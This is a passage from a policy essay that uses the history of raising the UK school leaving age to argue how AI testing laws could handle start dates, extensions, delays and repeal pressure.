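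The problem in schools also had a narrow remedy, an earlier summer leaving date that came in in 1976 and left the leaving age at sixteen. An AI regulator could likewise drop a pointless test without suspending the whole duty. Khan points out that binding rules need public consultation and reasons for each change. These requirements would slow the regulator down, but they would also make it harder for the companies to rewrite the tests in private.

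### Would legislators simply move the date?

In a 1944 debate, Sir Herbert Williams objected that a later Parliament could change any start date, reminding supporters of a date that "one Parliament does not bind another". He was right. No wording can stop a later legislature from changing a start date, and the EU and Colorado have both moved the start dates of their AI laws since 2025.

But a clause can affect how much pressure legislators face to move the date. Companies have a powerful case for delay if they face a duty they cannot meet or a ban on new products, and a weaker one if the law offers a review they can obtain. The simpler duty therefore helps protect the backstop as well as avoid empty compliance.

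The built-in extensions let legislators grant six more months without reopening the rest of the law, which might have helped in Colorado, where a postponement ended in a much weaker Act. But an extension is also easier to pass than a new law, so some delays will happen that otherwise would not. The limit of two extensions keeps the added delay to a year unless the legislature passes an amendment.

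Once a duty has begun, its opponents may find it harder to reverse. *Raising the school leaving—while learning from another age* found that opposition to the higher leaving age continued well after 1947, and there were attempts to lower it again. The Conservative government of the 1950s considered returning it to fourteen, according to The Conversation, but it stayed at fifteen. By then the classrooms and teachers were in place. An AI testing duty would have fewer supporters, but even the simpler review would give evaluators regular work and customers reports to compare. If a legislature postponed the full duty, companies would still have to report incidents and give evaluators access, unless the legislature repealed those duties too.
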